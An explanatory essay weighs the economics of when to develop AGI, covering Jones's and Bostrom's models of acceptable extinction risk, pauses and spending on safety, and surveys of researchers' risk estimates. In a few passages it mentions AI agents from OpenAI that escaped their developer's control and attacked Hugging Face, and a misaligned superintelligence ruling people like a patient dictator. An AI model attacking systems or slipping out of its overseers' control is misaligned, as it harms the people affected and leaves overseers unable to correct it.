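In a simpler model, Jones lets the danger accumulate for as long as people use the AI. With 10 percent growth, a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction and logarithmic utility, it is best to use the AI for 40 years and then stop. This makes people 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is best to stop at once. Jones made up both risks to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

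Logarithmic utility also implies that people should accept any risk short of certain death for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists use a γ above 1. With a γ of 2 or more, wealth alone justifies only a small risk, so the case for a large gamble depends on health. The break-even risk then depends on what AGI could cure. For someone with 40 years left, eliminating cancer would add about three years, making the break-even risk 7 percent. Ten extra years would raise it to 20 percent.

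Even these figures may be too high, because they are based on the assumption that people care only about the average number of years they get. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, though the formula values taking that gamble the same as declining it.

The formula also treats failure as death for everyone, which Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, disputes. He argues that a misaligned superintelligence might act like a patient dictator, who takes some of what people produce but leaves them enough to go on producing. If life under it were worth V_b, the break-even risk would be:

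p* = (V₁ − V₀)/(V₁ − V_b)

Suppose γ is 2, income rises tenfold, and the bad outcome leaves people with lives worth half of today's value (V_b = 3) instead of killing them. The highest acceptable risk of that outcome then rises from 13 to 23 percent. It would fall below 13 percent if life under the machine were worse than death. Thompson's argument is much weaker if robots can produce the same things more cheaply.

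### Paying to reduce the risk

The risk also depends on how much people spend to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the same $10 million value of a life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of death worth $100,000 to an average American. That is more than a year of the country's output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3 percent.

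How much to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent.

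Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of output a year was worthwhile in 65 percent of them, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. In another 33 percent, the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did too little to reduce it. These results place no value on future generations. Counting as many future people as are alive today, with longer lives ahead of them, raises the average to 18.4 percent.

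One percent of American output is about $300 billion a year. The estimate shows that a small risk of extinction can justify spending very large sums, but its ranges for how much spending can reduce that risk are guesses. There may also be too few trained researchers to spend that much well at first. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

### The cost of waiting

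In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom asked what humanity loses by developing technology slowly. Other galaxies could support vast numbers of people, so each year of delay in settling them prevents an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny part of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This holds only if possible future people count as much as people alive now. Bostrom also noted that anyone who cares only about existing people has a reason to hurry, since those people will soon be dead.

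In her 2023 essay "The Costs of Caution", the journalist Kelsey Piper took seriously the complaint that people who wanted a moratorium on AI had forgotten the terminally ill. About 150,000 people die every day, she wrote, and AI could take the world from tens of thousands of top medical researchers to hundreds of millions. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer by 2200 might then expect one within years. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living much longer. She still wanted to slow AI development, because humanity could not recover from the worst possible mistake.

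Her dilemma has a simple arithmetic. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AGI would eventually prevent a share f of deaths, a year's delay costs 62 million × f lives. If the delay also reduces the risk of extinction, it saves 8.2 billion × the reduction. The two are equal when:

reduction in extinction risk = 62 million × f / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points × f

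If AGI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AGI by more than 0.38 percentage points. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should wait, because it would fall by a full point, but someone who puts it at 2 percent should not, because it would fall by only 0.2 points. A slow roll-out of new medicines does not reduce the harm from delay, since cures that would have taken 20 years to arrive would take 21.

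Counting years of life instead of lives favours waiting, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AGI cured diseases without slowing ageing, it might give each of them 15 more years, while the average person would lose about 40 years in an extinction. That difference would cut the break-even reduction by more than half. If AGI could make old people young again, someone who died waiting for it would lose about as many years as someone killed in an extinction.

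### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, for people alive now, to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play that game stays safe. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average, compared with 40 now. Developing it would then raise average remaining life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

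Bostrom calculates how long it would be best to delay AGI while safety research reduces the risk, just as a patient can wait for a better surgeon.

| Risk of extinction if launched now | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
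| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Waiting makes sense as long as the risk removed by another year of delay outweighs the ordinary deaths that occur in that year. Waiting usually reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile if safety research is very slow, while a short wait is enough to remove most of the risk if research is very fast.

These waiting times depend heavily on a simplification. Bostrom gets a life expectancy of 40 years by assuming that one person in 40 dies each year. The actual figure is about one in 130, because most people are young or middle-aged and their deaths are decades away. With the actual rate in his model, the wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait would be slightly shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. So even for someone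 who cares only about existing people, a delay of a few years does much less harm than Bostrom's table suggests.

His advice about when to pause depends less on that number. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of AGI and before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself and use it in the research. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should base the length of the pause on the results. This requires them to keep control of the system while they study it, which OpenAI failed to do with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

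Others have also found pauses worthwhile. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include them, but because of a coding error it did not always find the best policy. The corrected version, from August 2025, includes cases where some pause is best.

### Future generations and discounting

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately leaves out people who don't exist yet, and this provoked the fiercest criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that its assumptions settle the answer in advance, because if only existing people count, and only AI can make them nearly immortal, they should obviously gamble almost everything on AI. Bostrom replied that he was working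 out what one moral view implies, as philosophers often do, and that this view might be one component of a more plausible one.

Counting future people greatly lowers the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a delay. If extinction would prevent another 100 billion people from living, the break-even reduction for a year's delay falls from 0.76 percentage points to 0.06, even if AGI would have prevented every death that year. With the numbers in "Astronomical Waste", the break-even reduction is practically zero.

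A middle position is that extinction would defeat the wishes of living people even if unborn people had no claims of their own, because living people want their children to have a future and many want humanity to continue. The strength of those wishes is uncertain. Stefan Schubert and colleagues surveyed British and American people and found in 2019 that only a minority thought extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of humanity. When told to assume that humanity would go on to a very good future if it survived, most people thought extinction was uniquely bad. Supporters of AGI promise a very good future, so the second result seems more relevant here.

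Some people discount the future, giving a year of life less weight the later it comes. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years now, and Bostrom's break-even risk falls from 97 to about 44 percent. Discounting therefore usually favours waiting in his models. It can favour going sooner if life after AGI would be far better than life now, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

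When Jones discounts the future less, with γ at 2 and unlimited income, the break-even risk falls from 7 to 3 percent because there is more future to lose. But if AGI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the break-even risk from 30 to 91 percent. He had kept the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths made the population grow faster forever, and the extra future people came to dominate total welfare. When he instead fixed the number of births and doubled lifespans, the break-even risk was 50 percent. Because the result depends so much on the assumption about births, it is a poor basis for risking everyone's life.

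### Whose risk, whose benefit

Extinction would kill everyone, but the benefits of AGI could be very uneven. If AGI added 40 years to every life, the break-even risk would be 83 percent for an 80-year-old with 8 years left and 40 percent for a 20-year-old with 60 years left. The acceptable risk also falls as income rises. With γ at 2 and a tenfold rise for everyone, an American who consumes half the average should accept a 26 percent risk, and one who consumes three times the average only 4 percent.

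Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want AGI sooner, and that governments that give extra weight to the worst-off have a further reason to hurry. This assumes that the worst-off would share in the gains. Someone who lost half their income to automation and got no better health care would be worse off even if AGI were perfectly safe. Jones's formula also breaks down for very poor people. With γ at 2, it implies that anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year would be better off dead, but billions of people live on less and want to go on living.

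The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient chooses his own operation, but a few companies and governments could launch AGI on behalf of 8 billion people without asking most of them. Supporters of speed can rightly answer that a delay would also be imposed on people without their agreement, including dying patients who would gladly take the chance. But people could end a pause at any time, although too late for those who die during it, while nobody could reverse an extinction.

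The people who decide may also gain more than others, through profit or fame as well as health. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to AI companies, even if their leaders are honest about the odds.

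### Cures without AGI

Some people think this is a false choice, because narrow AI could bring most of the benefits without the danger. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued in his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human" that companies should build powerful tools and avoid systems that combine high intelligence, generality and the ability to act on their own. Some examples from medicine support this view. AlphaFold is a narrow system, and researchers found rentosertib and zasocitinib with specialised software under human direction.

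If this is right, it changes both calculations. Suppose narrow AI would prevent 60 percent of the deaths that AGI would. Delaying AGI would then lead to only the other 40 percent, and the break-even risk reduction for a year's delay falls from 0.76 points to 0.30. The break-even risk also falls, because V₀ should describe life with narrow AI rather than life today. If someone with 40 years left would have 60 with narrow AI and 80 with AGI, the break-even risk is 25 percent rather than 50.

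The usual objection to building only narrow AI is that narrow tools speed up single steps, while medicine's biggest problem is choosing what to treat and how to test it. The "virtual biologist" in Amodei's forecasts would already be close to AGI. Narrow AI can also be dangerous, since a program that excels only at designing viral genomes could help someone start a pandemic. Limiting development to narrow AI may be difficult, because companies earn money from general models and researchers increasingly use them to run the specialised ones.

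The reply is more convincing for ageing and Alzheimer's disease than for infections and many single-gene diseases, whose causes scientists often know. New drugs from either kind of AI would also have to go through trials, so in the first few years AGI's lead over narrow AI might be smaller than one would expect from its greater intelligence.

Bostrom's models support the narrow route in one respect. If people became confident that medicine without AGI would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, since most people now alive could still expect to live to see it. With progress against ageing, people would lose much less by delaying AGI. He finds such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

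### The 2026 dispute over pace

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. He had in mind a modest delay, an "extra year or two". Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. President Trump said the United States would not slow down.

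A two-year delay saves as many existing lives as it loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points times the share of deaths that AGI would prevent. If AGI would prevent half of all deaths, the required cut is 0.76 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent needs to believe that two more years of work would remove about a thirteenth of it, which seems a modest requirement. Someone who puts it at 1 percent needs to believe that the same work would remove about three-quarters of it. Amodei and an opponent could therefore value lives in the same way and still disagree about whether to delay.

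There is some evidence that the two sides mostly share values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the study covered only what they said in public.

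Opponents of pacing also argue that a delay could increase the risk. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Thompson explains an argument by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster technological progress can lower the total risk by making people safe sooner. The argument is strongest for dangers that people face every year until they have better protection, such as engineered diseases, and weaker if most of the danger comes from launching AGI itself, because an earlier launch leaves less time to prepare.

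Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, want an international ban on developing more advanced AI. They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so two years of ordinary safety work would make little difference to them. A ban would need much stricter enforcement than Amodei's plan, and Bostrom worries that the system for enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

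In the simplest kind of pause, the leading company stops and uses up its lead. This requires no new law and ends when a rival catches up. But Bostrom estimates the lead at a few months, so no company could gain an extra year or two this way unless its competitors also agreed to slow down. For American companies, those competitors include Chinese ones.

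## Which outcomes do researchers think most likely?

Most AI researchers expect advanced AI to do more good than harm. Most also see at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something about as bad, and the same person often holds both views. We know much less about which benefits they expect, because surveys have covered extinction repeatedly and fusion or cures hardly at all.

### The AI Impacts surveys

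*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 AI Impacts survey answered by 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day and divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as extinction. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68 percent of respondents, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, as did 58 percent of all respondents. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

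Researchers typically rate a moderately good outcome as the single most likely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the full distribution of answers to the first survey, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers a similar question in 2019.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
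| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% |

Each figure is the median for its own row, so the columns don't add up to 100. Between 2016 and 2023, the median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20 percent to 10 percent. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in both years, and the mean in 2023 was 9 percent.

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16 percent, because a minority gave very high estimates.

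AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, it wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18 percent.

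Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. Across three versions of the question combined, about 47 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent in 2023, and 51 percent did in 2024. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once slightly more than half of them answer 10 or higher. The small rise in the mean is a better measure of the change.

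Respondents in 2024 also gave earlier dates than in the previous round. They saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years sooner, and of machines able to do every occupation by 2098, 18 years sooner. These two milestones are nearly identical, but their dates were still 56 years apart. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of one median year. Its reanalysis of the 2023 survey, which combines the answers about tasks and occupations, puts the chance of full automation at 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103.

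Even the newest of these answers predate the agents' attack on Hugging Face and the mathematical proofs of 2026. AI Impacts also thinks the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

### Forecasters, safety leaders and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute got much lower numbers in a 2022 tournament, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters, 3 percent among AI experts and 4.75 percent among people who study threats to human survival in general. Individual answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent, even after excluding the top and bottom 5 percent and people who answered zero.

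People who work on AI safety are far more worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers who were due to attend a summit on existential security gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports still higher estimates from people who attended a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was in the range of 40 to 60 percent.

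| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
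| Audience at Harvard | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 40–60% |

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10 percent across 241 models, with nine-tenths of the estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The estimates probably come from published polls in the models' training data, so their agreement isn't further evidence for the figure.

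Results from other surveys aren't directly comparable because the questions were different. When Cian O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, only 3 percent named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a researcher can believe there is a small chance of existential catastrophe and still worry more about something else. In 2024, 83 percent of the AI Impacts respondents thought AI-generated falsehoods such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said so of powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

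Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody took further action. They still put five above 10 percent assuming reasonable, cost-effective precautions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the estimates run to 2030. They can cover much smaller events than the extinction polls do, though the 2030 date makes them sound more alarming. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The 24 categories also overlap, so adding their probabilities would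 not give the total risk.

The most recent poll is a small one by the news site Cybernews, which surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, 19.4 percent expected somewhat negative effects and 9.7 percent, or ten people, expected extremely negative ones. About 22 percent thought AGI already existed, while 52 percent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

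AI experts are generally more hopeful than the public. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The public also predicted slower progress than experts on 71 percent of questions in an ongoing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. For example, the typical expert thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the typical member of the public said 10 percent.

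### Why the numbers differ

Some of the difference comes from what counts as a catastrophe. The tournament's question covered only extinction, whereas those from AI Impacts and the safety summit also covered humanity's permanent loss of power, which many people find easier to imagine. Deadlines also matter, because a catastrophe in 2150 would count towards a question with no date but not towards one that ends in 2100.

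Some questions also tell people to assume that AGI will exist. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, the two kinds of answer should fit together like this:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, if AGI arrives by then)

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 9 percent on the question that assumed high-level machine intelligence and 16 percent on the one that didn't. Assuming it should have raised the estimate. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2100, and a 10 percent chance that it would then end in catastrophe, should answer 10 percent when AGI is assumed and 5 percent when it isn't. Respondents to the question that assumed high-level machine intelligence had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, which may have reminded them of other ways things could go.

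The answers were inconsistent in another way. In 2023, one randomly chosen group of researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment in any way, and their median answer was 5 percent. Another group estimated the chance that it would do so because people couldn't control it, and their median was 10 percent, even though the narrower event can't be likelier than the broader one. Such results suggest that many researchers don't have a settled number in mind and work one out when somebody asks.

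Careless reporting can also change what an estimate means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average answer was 23 percent. Its report at first presented this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. Someone certain that rapid progress won't happen could still expect 23 percent of the panel to say that it had.

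The choice of respondents probably matters most. People who fear AI are more likely to attend a summit about it or a talk on its dangers. But Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

But discussion did not much change the minds of the 22 forecasters and experts whom Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together, and even one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

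The sceptics and the concerned group agreed far more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time. They therefore disagreed more about how soon serious harm might come and how bad it would be than about whether AI could cause it.

### Dietterich's objection and Grace's reply

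Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions reflected the outlook of people who already feared extinction. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answers to such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he would have preferred a careful analysis of particular risks.

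Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She points out that nearly everyone who completed the survey answered two kinds of question about extinction-like outcomes, and only one kind assumed high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent for each of the four wordings. This is a good answer to the objection about assumptions, but it doesn't address Dietterich's other complaint, because readers can't tell from a single probability which dangers lie behind it or what would reduce them.

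Other critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to reply. Only 15 percent of those invited in 2023 replied, although this is normal for a survey of its size, and O'Donovan and colleagues got replies from only 4 percent. Grace answers that the invitation didn't mention risk and that respondents were paid. The best evidence for her view is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so people with a keen interest in the subject can't have produced that figure.

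Sceptics such as Dietterich may have stayed away too. A tiny poll of people who declined in 2024 led Grace to guess that at most about 10 percent of them did so because of their opinions. If all of those people would have put the risk at zero, and everyone else who declined would have answered as the respondents did, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5 percent on the question about long-run effects. The median on that question would therefore stay at 5 percent under a fair amount of this bias, but not if most of the 85 percent who didn't respond were sceptics.

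Grace accepts that the experts are inconsistent and that her questions don't measure how much of the risk is literal extinction. She suspects the share may be low, since researchers often say they worry more about other things. News reports saying that "AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction" therefore overstate what the survey found.

People may also give numbers that are much too high because they aren't used to thinking about tiny probabilities. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of AI risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk would probably type 0 or 1 rather than 5.

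### Forecasters' record

We can check what these groups predicted about AI's abilities, though nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it. They have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2016 AI researchers thought AI would be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022. Their forecast that machines would match amateur translators by 2024 was closer.

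Researchers also misjudge which abilities will come first. In a 2023 survey, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Three years later, people were using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Those problems may not all meet the survey's standard, but the forecast for mathematics looks too cautious.

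Superforecasters did worse than domain experts on a similar question. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while domain experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

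These failures are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' late dates for advanced AI. They are weaker evidence against the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, since someone who misjudges AI's progress in mathematics could still be right about whether AI would kill people. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

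Predictions about AI's use in the real world, by contrast, have often been premature. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Radiologists are still in demand. Researchers who correctly expect an ability to arrive early may still overestimate how quickly it will change a profession or the world.

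### Warnings from insiders

Several people who have worked at leading AI companies gave much more pessimistic assessments in autumn 2026. The safety researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not fully control or understand. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on giving AI systems human values, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times. Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI, wrote of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control "in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) gives no number from him.

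Later in the autumn, the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss.

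These are personal estimates from an unrepresentative group. According to the Czech site Smartmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it approached its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to take part, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviewees also know one another's arguments, so a dozen similar estimates are not independent.

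Some people dismiss such warnings as marketing for a powerful product, which is a more plausible explanation when the speaker is an employee than when the speaker has resigned. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers they should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Insiders are worth listening to about how fast AI is improving because they see new models before anyone else, but that early access gives them no experience of a machine takeover.

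Company and university researchers share a worry about the automation of AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025, and 20 of them ranked it among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive progress.

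The best-known AI researchers disagree just as widely. Hinton said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Yann LeCun considers the danger negligible. This disagreement is a good reason to prefer surveys to any one expert's estimate, despite the surveys' faults.

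### How fast researchers want AI to advance

Researchers who believe there is a serious risk don't always want to slow down. AI Impacts asks researchers what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. In 2024, 34 percent chose slower and 34 percent chose faster. Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5 to 9 percent. Researchers agreed far more about safety research, with 72 percent wanting society to give it a higher priority.

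Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey, apparently the Cybernews poll, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The events of 2026 could easily have changed minds, but the Cybernews poll had only 103 respondents, drawn from a different group, so the change could also come from who answered.

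Those who want to slow down disagree about how. Irving told Reuters that the calls from Amodei and Altman to pace development didn't go far enough. He thinks that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and that any of them could stop on its own.

### Forecasts of the benefits

No large survey appears to have asked AI researchers how likely AGI is to make fusion power cheap, cure most diseases or end poverty. The closest question, from AI Impacts, was about the pace of technology in general. In 2023 the typical respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 percent chance within 30 years. The typical respondent also thought it about as likely as not that AI systems doing nearly all research would make progress more than ten times faster within five years. So researchers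 think much faster science is plausible, but many expect it to take decades.

The available forecasts for fusion are mostly companies' own dates for selling electricity, and they don't include an estimate of how much AGI would help. Claims that AGI will "solve" fusion therefore rest on the opinions of people like Altman and Hassabis.

**Cures.** Pew found that 84 percent of AI experts and 44 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over 20 years. Better breast screening would count as a positive effect, so this is a much weaker claim than that AI will cure most diseases. Only individuals have made predictions about cures. Amodei, for example, predicted them 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, and Hassabis said in a 2025 American television interview that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade.

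**Growth.** Researchers have better forecasts for economic growth than for the other benefits, because Karger and colleagues asked several groups for numbers. Few of those groups expected explosive growth, even if AI progressed rapidly.

Researchers are mostly pessimistic about inequality. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 71 percent thought the possibility that AI would worsen economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. The Delphi experts treated inequality and unemployment as a single risk, one of five that they still considered more than 10 percent likely after precautions. Neither survey asked whether the poorest people would end up better off than they are now, which could happen even if inequality grew.

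In the 2023 survey, 47 percent of respondents were seriously concerned that automation would leave most people economically powerless. Of the 11 dangers listed, respondents worried least about people struggling to find meaning once machines did almost all the work.
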